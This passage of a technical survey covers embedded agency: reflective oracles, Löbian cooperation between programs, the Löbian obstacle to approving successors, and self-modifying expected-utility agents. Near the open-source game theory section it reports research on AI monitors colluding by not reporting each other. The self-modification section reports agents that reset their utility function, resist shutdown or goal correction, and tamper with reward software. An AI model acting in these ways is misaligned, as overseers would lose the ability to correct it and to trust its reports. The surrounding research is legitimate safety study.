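- If P(T(x) = 0) > 1 − p, then O(T, x, p) = 0 with certainty.

If neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities. This happens when T outputs 1 with probability exactly p, and it can also happen when T sometimes runs forever.

Suppose a program T queries the oracle about itself, with p = 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the result. T can include its own code in the query by quining. If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

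- If q is below 1/2, T outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then answer 1 with certainty, so q would have to be 1.
- If q is above 1/2, T outputs 0 more than half the time. The oracle must then answer 0 with certainty, so q would have to be 0.
- If q is exactly 1/2, T outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither condition applies, so the oracle can go on answering at random.

The oracle therefore has to answer this query by tossing a fair coin. If it always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong.

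A solution for one awkward program doesn't guarantee one for all programs at once, since their queries can refer to each other in endless loops. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists. Any set of answer probabilities determines how each program would behave, and the probabilities can then be revised to match that behaviour. The theorem guarantees that at least one set already matches the behaviour it produces.

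They also show how an agent can use the oracle to choose. In their example, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. Suppose $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375.

The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes the action whose number matches the answer. Here the answer is 0, so the agent takes action 0 and gets the $20. The agent never runs E, so it avoids infinite loops even when E refers to other agents that are asking about this one.

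When several such agents play a one-round game, they always play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. In matching pennies, the agents randomize using the oracle's random answers. The opponents are part of the world program, so nobody has to list them separately.

This doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a program that computes what would happen under each action. They follow causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects. Their world program has a marked slot for the agent's choice.

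### What the oracle achieves, and at what price

Leike and colleagues apply reflective oracles to agents that learn over time. They define a class containing every strategy that a program can compute using a given reflective oracle. The class includes all ordinary computable strategies and, for any prior over the class that belongs to a broad, approximable kind, a best response to that prior. A player can therefore give positive probability to opponents who reason the same way it does, which solves the grain of truth problem.

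Players who don't know the rules of the game can fail to approach an equilibrium even if they have a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins a third. The second player could do much better, but because of its prior, it believes that any change of strategy will almost certainly lead to a reward of zero forever. It always has something to lose, so it never tests this belief. The first player has a similar belief, and they never approach an equilibrium.

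Their remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. This makes the agent explore enough to correct mistaken beliefs. In any computable game, if all the players do this, then for any margin ε, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response approaches 1 over time. The agents learn only about situations that come up, so they may still respond badly in situations that never do.

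Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns plain Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They supply the proof and show that the players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, as the earlier paper had claimed. The result is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise, yet some games, like matching pennies, have only randomised equilibria.

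All these agents need unlimited processing power. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agents also know every consequence of their beliefs, so they have none of the logical uncertainty that a real embedded agent has. Every player must also consult the same oracle. Since different reflective oracles correspond to different equilibria, choosing an oracle settles some of what the players were supposed to work out by reasoning about each other.

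Leike and colleagues prove, however, that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce approximations that converge on it. At each stage, the program adds a query to a table of approximate answers and makes the answers more precise, backtracking when the table becomes inconsistent. Every entry eventually settles, but nobody can tell from the program's progress how close it is to that point.

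### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, use these oracles to build a version of AIXI whose possible worlds can contain agents as powerful as itself. Joint AIXI is a simpler idea that applies AIXI's usual prior to its own actions too. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows how Joint AIXI can fail in nearly the simplest possible environment.

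In this environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives its choice back as its reward. A person would spot the pattern almost at once. But for some sequences of actions, no matter how long joint AIXI runs, its probability for the correct next reward keeps falling short of 1 by more than a fixed amount. Ordinary AIXI treats actions as given and predicts only what follows from them, so it learns the pattern whatever actions it takes. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it is wrong about rewards.

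This result is weaker than a proof that joint AIXI fails, because an adversary picks the actions in the proof, and no program could compute them. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. AIXI's predictor normally reserves some probability for the possibility that the sequence stops. A partial repair is to rescale its predictions so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1. The predictor then learns any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, even when an adversary picks the actions. Whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

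The paper favors the reflective version, in which the agent's actions come from the same class of processes as its hypotheses, and calls this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Its main reservation is that reflective AIXI still has unbounded computing power, so it is unclear what we can learn from the model about an agent that improves itself.

AIXI predicts only what it will observe if it takes a given action. The self-predicting agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also have to learn about themselves, much as they learn about anything else. Reflective oracles are one way to give these agents a grain of truth. The paper constructs an alternative, the "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

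When an agent models itself as part of the universe and predicts everything together, its own action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Two agents may behave alike because they have a common origin, like two instances of the same AI model or two organisms with the same genes, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem. The universal version expects some similarity from the start, because it gives higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two copies of a program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, since the description only has to spell out the program once.

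### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that follows causal decision theory defects, because its choice has no effect on its copy's choice, and it gets 1 more by defecting whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

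Evidential decision theory instead recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. The expected payoffs are then

cooperate: 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q

defect: 1q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q.

Cooperating is better when q is above 3/4. For an exact copy q is 1, so both cooperate and get 2. The self-predicting agents reason this way and can cooperate with their copies. But a slight similarity isn't enough. A preference for short descriptions guarantees some correlation between an agent and the rest of the universe, but q may still be well below 3/4 for the opponent the agent meets.

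Demski and Garrabrant are less sure how to extend the reasoning beyond exact copies. One idea is that an agent fully controls its exact copies, in a logical sense, and that this control drops sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they don't know how to make that precise.

Because these agents treat their own choices as evidence, they don't generally end up in ordinary Nash equilibria. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines two replacements. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others resemble it. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents do as well as they can given their actual similarity. The paper proves that self-predicting agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they reach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions.

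The difference matters for an agent and its copy. Learning makes the agents' predictions accurate for the history that actually occurs. If both always defect, neither sees what would happen if it cooperated. Each could keep believing that its copy would defect even if it cooperated, and given that belief, defecting is its best choice. This belief is again a spurious counterfactual, and accurate predictions of each other's actual moves don't remove it.

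### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

Open-source game theory studies programs that can read each other's code. These programs have another way to cooperate, and self-reference helps them do it. The simplest cooperator, CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate and no opponent can exploit them, but an extra space in one program's code makes both defect.

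FairBot's choice depends on what its opponent does rather than on how the opponent's code is written. It cooperates if it can prove in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Levine recounts a proof by Barász, Christiano and four colleagues that both cooperate. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".

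1. Suppose PA proves P. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
2. PA can check this from the code of the two programs, so it proves □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The proof has the same form as the one that leads an agent to take five dollars instead of ten. In both cases, finding a proof of a sentence causes the programs to make it true, but here the sentence happens to describe a good outcome. FairBot also cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too, so no opponent can defect against a cooperating FairBot as long as PA proves only truths about these programs.

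FairBot, however, follows a fixed rule that somebody wrote, rather than comparing its options and choosing to cooperate. Game theory can instead assess the player's choice of which program to submit, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium for this purpose in 2004. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two FairBots qualify, because an opponent that defects against FairBot gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. Two programs that always defect also qualify, so the theory allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

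### Limited proofs and nested simulations

FairBot's search for a proof may never end. DupocBot(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is a version that always stops because it considers only proofs of at most k characters. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Löb's theorem avoids a regress that seems to rule out cooperation, in which proving that one bot cooperates requires proving that it finds a proof, which requires a further proof, and so on beyond any length limit.

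Levine suggests starting with two particular programs in a weak system and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. It would be useful to know whether this k grows only polynomially with the length of the programs, because if it grew much faster, the search might never be practical for real programs.

In the Lean formalization by Duclaux and colleagues, an automated pipeline writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. The paper also settles the outcome of a match between DupocBot and CupodBot, which had been an open problem. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

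A rival approach returns to simulation and uses chance to stop the infinite regress. A program simulates its opponent and copies the resulting move, except that with a small probability it cooperates without running the simulation. Suppose that probability is 5%. When two such programs meet, each program in the chain of simulations has a 5% chance of ending it, so the chain contains 20 programs on average, including the one at the top. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so the top program cooperates too. However, an opponent that always defects exploits the program 5% of the time.

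Supporters of simulation consider it more robust and less mind-bending than Löb's theorem. Duclaux and colleagues see less difference between the two approaches, since a simulation that finishes is a proof of what the simulated program does.

Their paper also covers programs that can't read each other's code in full. Each program receives only probabilities for what its opponent might be, which could reflect, for example, that both come from the same family of AI models. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, making programs more transparent to each other increased the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation in an evolutionary model where more successful programs become more common.

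Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a warning, because the cooperation in their experiments represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. Each system might gain by reporting the other's misbehaviour, but both may be better off if neither does. They conclude that people who rely on such checks should pay attention to how much the systems can find out about each other.

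## Approving a successor by proof

Two FairBots can work out each other's moves because both are short, fixed programs with only two options. But an agent that builds an improved version of itself, like the chess robot with its new evaluation routine, usually can't work out its successor's moves.

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and was good at it. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses their case to illustrate justified trust in a later or smarter agent whose exact actions nobody can predict. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a novelist who remarked on the difficulty of writing characters smarter than their author. In formal models, the idea becomes a rule that an agent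 may mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. The agent can try to prove "every action my successor takes will be safe", but it can't rely on knowing which actions those will be.

An agent that improves itself many times needs this kind of trust at each step. In a 2015 MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares reviewed attempts to model this trust using agents that reason by formal proof. They doubted that real agents would act on proofs alone, but considered proof-based agents the best formal model then available.

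### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) set out the basic model in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent, A, has a goal G and a formal system T at least as strong as PA. It follows one rule:

take an action a only if T proves "if I take a, then G".

One of its options is to build a successor, B, with the same goal, the same system and the same rule. B will see things that A hasn't seen and may have longer to search for proofs, so A can't say in advance what B will do. Assume that B always finds some action that passes its test. A has to reason as follows:

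1. A reads B's code. T proves that if B takes an action b, then B has found a proof in T of "if B takes b, then G", or b → G for short.
2. To follow its own rule, A needs a proof in T that building B leads to G.
3. Whatever b turns out to be, A knows only □(b → G). To conclude that b leads to G, it needs □(b → G) → (b → G), and it needs this for every b that B might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given b only if T already proves b → G.

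A can approve B only if T proves, for each action B might take, that the action achieves G. But then A could choose any of these actions itself and wouldn't need B. A property tiles if an agent that has it doesn't want to remove it from its later selves or successors. This rule doesn't tile, because an agent that follows it can't approve a successor that also follows it.

A small example shows how little A can prove. Suppose A wants B to produce large prime numbers. B goes through all the proofs in T and outputs every number that T proves to be prime. A knows that 15 is not prime but can't prove in T that B will never output it. B outputs 15 if and only if T proves "15 is prime", and since T also proves that 15 is not prime, this happens only if T is inconsistent. Proving that B will never output 15 would amount to proving that T is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem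 rules out.

When B shows A a proof, such as a proof that some number is prime, A can check the steps and accept the result. The obstacle concerns proofs that don't exist yet. A could insist on checking each of B's proofs before B acts on it, but then A would have to stay on as a supervisor, and a successor that thinks much faster than A would spend most of its time waiting. A single agent faces the same obstacle when it asks whether its own reasoning next week will lead it to good actions, with its later self in the role of B.

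### Successors with weaker systems

A can approve B if A reasons in a stronger system than B does. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ plus every sentence of the form "if T₀ proves P, then P". T₁ supplies the step that A was missing, so an agent that uses T₁ can build one that uses T₀. Adding the same kind of axioms about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. For the prime generator, one extra axiom would be enough, namely that T₀ is consistent. T₀ can prove by calculation that any given composite number is not prime, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that the number is prime.

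An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a hundred generations of successors, each slightly weaker than the one before. The last uses T₀ and can't approve a copy of itself. Even an agent that trusted every Tₙ at once would have a finite line of successors, because it has to give its first successor some particular Tₙ, which allows only n more generations.

A designer could pick a starting number so large that no agent would ever use it up. PA is also strong enough for most practical calculations, so even the last agent in the line would lose little in practice. The bigger problem is that no agent can trust an equal. An agent that meets an exact copy of itself can't rely on the copy's reasoning, and an agent that wants to become a better reasoner has to hand its goal to something with fewer axioms. Rogers (2021), in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, notes that this problem looks like a serious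 one for people too, if they want to build an artificial intelligence and can trust only a reasoner strictly weaker than themselves.

### Parametric polymorphism

Another escape lets every generation use the same system. It is called parametric polymorphism, a programmers' term for code that works unchanged on many types of data. T gets a new symbol, κ, which stands for some whole number, but no axiom says which one. For every sentence φ(κ), T also gets the axiom

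if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The new axioms state that T's own theorems are true, but only after κ is lowered by one. This is safe whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axioms hold trivially because their condition, κ > 0, is false, so everything T proves is true when κ is 0. The axioms are therefore true when κ is 1, because they then state only that T's theorems are true with 0 in place of κ. So everything T proves is also true when κ is 1, and the same argument covers every later number.

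Suppose A's goal is to avoid accidents. It requires a proof that there will be none from today until κ days from now. B takes over tomorrow and requires a proof that there will be none from tomorrow until κ days after that. If κ is 0, A's period ends today and B can't affect it. If κ is greater than 0, A applies the new axiom to B's proof and concludes that no accident will happen from tomorrow until κ − 1 days after that, which is the last day of A's period. If A can also show that today is safe, it can approve B, even though both reason in T.

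The method works because a day passes between A's decision and B's. If A asks a copy of itself for a proof on the same day, it can use the result only with κ − 1 in place of κ, which is one day short of what its rule requires. T also can't prove that κ is greater than 0, since it could then prove its own consistency. Because κ is always finite, the method suits goals such as "no accident for the next κ days" better than goals with no time limit. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that technical devices of this sort avoid the obstacle but only partly address the underlying puzzles about rational coherence.

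### The button nobody presses

An apparent alternative to the countdown is an endless line of agents, each trusting the next. Agent 1's system includes the claim that agent 2's system proves only truths, agent 2's includes the same claim about agent 3's, and so on. No system includes this claim about itself, which seems to avoid Löb's theorem, and no generation has to be weaker than the last.

Now suppose that somebody has to press a button. Any day will do, as long as somebody presses it eventually. There is one agent for each day, and an agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. Agent 1 reasons:

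1. Agent 2 will act only on a proof that it or a later agent will press the button.
2. Whatever agent 2 proves is true.
3. So agent 2 or a later agent will press the button, and I don't have to.

Agent 2 reasons the same way about agent 3, and so does each later agent about its successor. No agent ever presses the button, although every agent has proved that some agent will. This is the procrastination paradox. The agents' trust has no grounds, because each proof depends on the next and the sequence never ends.

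*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the same thing can happen with reflective oracles. Let Cᵢ be the claim that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Agent i must press if the oracle gives Cᵢ₊₁ a probability below 1, and otherwise may either press or not. Suppose the oracle gave some Cᵢ a probability below 1. Since Cᵢ is true whenever Cᵢ₊₁ is, Cᵢ₊₁ would also have a probability below 1. Agent i would then have to press, which would make Cᵢ certain and contradict the assumption. So the oracle must give every Cᵢ a probability of 1. No agent then has to press, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if none of them does.

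A commenter on the post compares the faulty argument to a proof by induction with no base case. If the chain of successors has to end, because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a countdown, the last agent has no successor to leave the button to. Parametric polymorphism prevents the paradox in this way. If the goal is that somebody presses the button within κ days, T can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so an agent can't justify leaving the job to its successor and has to press at once, even if it has a good reason to wait until tomorrow.

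Fallenstein suggested restricting what agents may care about so that sufficiently late actions make very little difference to utility. An agent that values the future less and less has a reason not to put things off. But the restriction also applies to goals that people might not want to discount. A commenter on the post asked whether there is any time t at which a wonderful civilization could die out and still have been almost as good as one that lasts forever.

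Another participant found it hard to take the paradox seriously, because many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems and such problems seem unlikely to come up. The usual answer is that a person can see immediately, even in the infinite case, that the only way to get the job done is to press the button now, so the formal agents are missing something that people have. Their error is also hard to detect, because everything they have seen on any day is compatible with somebody pressing the button later. A system can therefore make this mistake without ever contradicting itself.

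### From proof to probability

Löb's theorem is about proof, but an agent could act on what is very probable instead. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They add that he didn't show that any such agent tiles.

Löb's proof depends on the rule that □(P → Q) and □P together give □Q. If □P means "P has a probability of at least 0.9", this rule fails, because P → Q and P can each have a probability of 0.9 while Q has a probability of only 0.8. Raising the threshold to 1 restores the rule, but Löb's proof also needs □P → □□P. A system that gives P a probability of 1 would then have to be certain that this probability is exactly 1, and a system that describes its own probabilities can fall just short of that.

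Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barász worked out such a system at a MIRI workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Tarski proved that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then construct the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". Christiano and his colleagues replaced truth with a probability, Pr, that the system's own sentences can mention. Their reflection principle says that for any sentence φ and any fractions a and b,

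if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

The system therefore has access to its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not necessarily to their exact values. This is enough to handle the liar paradox. Let S be the sentence "Pr(S) is less than 0.7".

- If Pr(S) were below 0.7, the system would be certain of that, and therefore of S. Pr(S) would have to be 1.
- If Pr(S) were above 0.7, the system would be certain of that too, and S would be certainly false. Pr(S) would have to be 0.
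- If Pr(S) is exactly 0.7, the principle doesn't make the system certain either way. It can go on giving a probability of 0.7 to the claim that Pr(S) is very slightly lower.

The sentence gets a stable probability, much as a reflective oracle answers an awkward query at random. The two are similar because reflective oracles were derived from this logic. In both cases a fixed-point theorem shows that a solution exists but not how to compute it. The probabilistic logic also fails the procrastination paradox. It can represent its own probabilities without contradiction and still assign probability 1 to the claim that somebody will press a button that nobody presses.

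### What a logical inductor trusts

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues, describes an algorithm that a computer could run in principle, but far too slowly for practical use. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as a theorem prover produces new results. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast, and the algorithm sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. A system of prices that meets this condition is called a logical inductor.

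Suppose an inductor kept pricing sentences at 60 cents when it could be expected to price them at 90 cents a year later. A trader could buy shares early and sell them late, and over many such sentences its profits would grow without limit. An inductor can't be exploited this way indefinitely, so its present prices come to match the later prices it expects. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a property they call self-trust. Roughly, given that its later probability for φ will be above p, an inductor's present probability for φ is at least p, with errors that shrink towards zero over time. This is a case of Vingean reflection, because the inductor doesn't have to know what its later reasoning will be, only that it will have reasoned for longer.

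Treating "above p" as a sharp cutoff fails for some self-referential sentences. Let φ be the sentence "next year my probability for φ will be below 0.7". If next year's probability is 0.7 or more, φ is false, so the inductor shouldn't defer to its later self. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by blurring the cutoff, so that the assumption takes effect gradually as the later probability rises past p.

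An inductor can't prove that its axioms are consistent. But for any computable limit on proof length, however fast the limit grows from day to day, the inductor becomes nearly certain that no contradiction has a proof shorter than the current limit. It learns this because traders in its market can profit from any persistent doubt. Someone who uses arithmetic for years without meeting a contradiction comes to trust it in a similar way.

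These results are about belief, and they leave much of the original question open. A would still have to know how B will act. Self-trust holds in the limit, but the theorem gives no date by which the errors become small, and A may have to decide before they do. The theorem also covers only the later prices of the same inductor, while an agent that improves itself may want a successor with a different design. Accurate beliefs about sentences don't provide good estimates for actions the agent doesn't take, as the troll's bridge shows. B could also have excellent beliefs and use them to pursue a goal other than A's. Demski and colleagues address action by sketching tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

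### Does trust require a proof?

Rogers argues that the obstacle never existed. A formal system consists of symbols and rules for manipulating them. Whether its theorems are true depends on what the symbols refer to, which the rules don't determine. A chess program that lacks the castling rule may follow its other rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about the game, and Löb's theorem isn't needed to explain why. Rogers sees this as a version of Hume's problem of induction. Nobody can justify a way of reasoning from first principles, but people go on reasoning because they believe, outside the logic, that it works where they apply it. An agent with this belief would accept B's proofs for the same reason that it accepts its own. It would start out less than certain of the belief, test it against the world and adapt when it failed.

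In the discussion under the post, Demski asked what the agent does with this extra belief. If it adds "T is sound" to its axioms, it gets a stronger system, T′. This is harmless if T is sound, but the new axiom covers only T, so the agent still can't trust anyone who reasons in T′, including itself. Adding "T, together with this very belief, is sound" would make the system inconsistent. If the agent instead keeps the belief out of its logic, and the belief doesn't affect what it does, it is still the agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described.

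Demski restated the problem in terms of belief and alief. In philosophy, an alief is an attitude that guides what people do whether or not they would endorse it. Demski uses "aliefs" for the axioms and theorems that inform an agent's actions, and "beliefs" for those it explicitly endorses. Someone who can ride a bicycle but can't explain how has aliefs about riding without the matching beliefs. An agent built on T alieves T but can't believe T, because it can't prove T sound. If it can trust another agent only by believing what that agent alieves, it can't trust a copy of itself.

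Rogers accepted the mathematics but rejected this last condition, arguing that A needs only to alieve B's beliefs, provided that they are sound. Both agents may hold any further assumptions, as long as they accept only proofs in T. Rogers added that a definition of trust by which agents can't trust themselves must be a bad one. For Demski, trusting B means being willing to rely on it for critical tasks, and Rogers's proposal fails that test in one of two ways. If A can act on proofs in T′ and B only on proofs in T, then A can approve B, but B is another weaker successor. Demski compared this to giving B a lobotomy. If A can also act only on proofs in T, it can't act on its belief that T is sound, so it can't approve B.

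Demski's argument applies to any agent that needs a proof before it acts. Rogers can avoid it by dropping that requirement and letting A build B based on an assumption that A can't prove. People do this constantly, and Demski later conceded that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. But this changes the design, which now needs a rule for how much to risk on the assumption and when to abandon it. Testing the assumption against experience won't always be enough. If every agent in an endless line is allowed to assume that its successor reasons correctly, they can all leave pressing the button to the next one, and the evidence will never prove them wrong.

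## Rewriting one's own policy under expected utility

An agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't need a proof before it acts, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop it from building a successor. It can compare replacing its evaluation routine with its other options by estimating the utility of each. Whether it then modifies itself depends on how it makes the estimate. But proving anything about this choice requires a definition of a self-modifying action, which is harder to give than it seems.

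### More policies than actions

The natural way to let an agent rewrite its policy is to give it one action for each policy, which switches the agent to that policy. But a policy assigns actions to observations, so adding actions creates more policies. A robot with n actions and two possible observations has n × n policies, which is more than n whenever n is greater than 1. If a policy can depend on everything the agent has done so far, Cantor's theorem implies that there are more policies than actions even when there are infinitely many actions.

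Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) avoid this problem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* by giving policies names. At each step, the agent picks an ordinary action and a name, and the policy with that name takes over at the next step. Picking the current policy's name keeps that policy in place. Program texts are natural names, since each text can stand for the policy its program computes. Some policies then have no name, but no computer program could have carried them out anyway.

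Demski and colleagues instead start with a fixed set of actions and mark some of them as self-modifying. Each marked action comes with a list of the situations in which it changes the agent's response, and the new response for each. It also has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. If the action is a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, the counterpart is the robot pretending to do so. They turn a policy into what they call its effective policy by replacing each self-modifying action with its counterpart and writing into the policy the responses that the action would have forced. The effective policy produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

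This requires the replacement process to end and to give the same result regardless of the order of replacements. Modifications must also be certain to work, and they can't depend on the current policy. A real agent would edit its source code and have to work out which of its responses the edit changed.

### Three ways to value one's own future

In Everitt and colleagues' model, what an agent does to itself depends on two details of its calculation. It can judge future events by its present utility function or by the one it will have then. It can also predict its future actions from its present policy or from the policy it will have then. They define three kinds of agent:

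- A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function, and predicts its actions from the policy it will actually have.

Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that resets its utility function to 1 in all circumstances. To put numbers on this, suppose the program gets an average of 0.6 utility per step when it plays properly and 0.1 when it moves at random. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a steady u per step is worth u/(1 − 0.9) = 10u in total. The program can leave itself alone, reset its utility function for good, or overwrite its move-choosing routine with one that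 moves at random. After a reset it has no reason to play well, so suppose that it moves at random in that case too. Counting from the next step, the agents value the options like this:

| Change | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Utility always 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Moves chosen at random | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent resets its utility function and then only has to make sure that nobody changes it back. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues consider, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its reward and may be hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

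The ignorant agent is indifferent between the three options, so it may damage its own policy by accident. For example, a Mars rover modifies its policy if it drives into a rock and damages its computer. Agents designed with dualistic assumptions are typically ignorant, because their model of the world contains no action that changes the agent.

The realistic agent doesn't modify itself, and Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about the environment depend on whether it has modified itself, and that its initial policy is optimal under the realistic valuation. Then every action chosen by its later policies is as good, by the original utility function, as the one the initial policy would have chosen. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, a replacement policy that would do worse after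 some observation has lower expected utility than the initial policy. A policy that is still optimal therefore won't choose that replacement.

The theorem allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the code run faster. It also allows a later policy that would behave terribly in situations that never come up. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true of ignorant agents, which may instead pick an optimal policy that does. Everitt and colleagues' result covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

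Steve Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will want to preserve its goals, since a future self that shares a goal is more likely to achieve it. The theorem supports his claim for only one of the three agents. Designers also don't always want an agent to preserve its goals. A realistic agent with a badly specified goal resists having it corrected. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it has a reason to stop learning. Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may also turn itself into one that doesn't explore, and then never find out how much utility taking the ten-dollar bill gives. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic chess program may still tamper with the board software to receive a high reward without winning.

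### Errors that grow and errors that don't

The realistic agent above always finds the best policy, which no agent in a complicated world can do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) adds four kinds of imperfection to the same model, and only one of the four gets worse over time.

That one is imperfect optimization. Suppose that, at the start, the agent's choice is worth at most ε less than the best choice available. At step t, its expected loss of future utility can be as large as

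min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the chess example, and 1/(1 − γ) is the most utility there is to lose. The exponential growth comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so a change that will be disastrous much later can look like a rounding error today.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent can lose at most 10. Its loss can reach 0.26 by step 10, 2.1 by step 30 and the full 10 by step 45. With γ = 0.5, it can lose at most 2 but can be losing all of it by step 6, so an agent that discounts the future more heavily can decay faster. The agent can also give itself any behaviour for an observation it considers sufficiently improbable and still stay within ε.

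The other three imperfections are a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, and discounting the future too heavily. Agents with these flaws can do badly from the first step, but self-modification makes them no worse, because they still optimize perfectly by their own somewhat mistaken standards and so have no reason to change. With γ = 0.9, a utility function that is off by at most 0.01 reduces performance by at most 0.2 out of 10, while beliefs that are off by 0.01 can reduce it by up to about 1.65. Wrong beliefs may therefore be much more harmful at first, even though their effect doesn't compound.

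These are worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues don't suggest that every imperfect agent will reach them. They compare the agent with one that can't modify itself, whose choices they assume are within ε of the best in every situation. How much the growth matters also depends on why the discount is there. Someone who cares less about later years loses at most ε, judged from the start. If designers instead added the discount because planning far ahead was too hard to compute, the later losses are real losses to them.

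It is not clear whether an agent that knew about its own ε would be more cautious, since its reasoning about ε would be subject to the same errors. The model is also limited because it still separates self-modifications from actions in the world. Tětek and colleagues point out that an embedded agent has no clear boundary between itself and its environment, so it may not be possible to define what counts as a self-modification.

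### Paying after the coin has landed

An agent can optimize perfectly and still want to replace its decision theory. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An agent that follows causal decision theory reasons that the boxes are already filled, so taking both gets it $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. It therefore takes both, but the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

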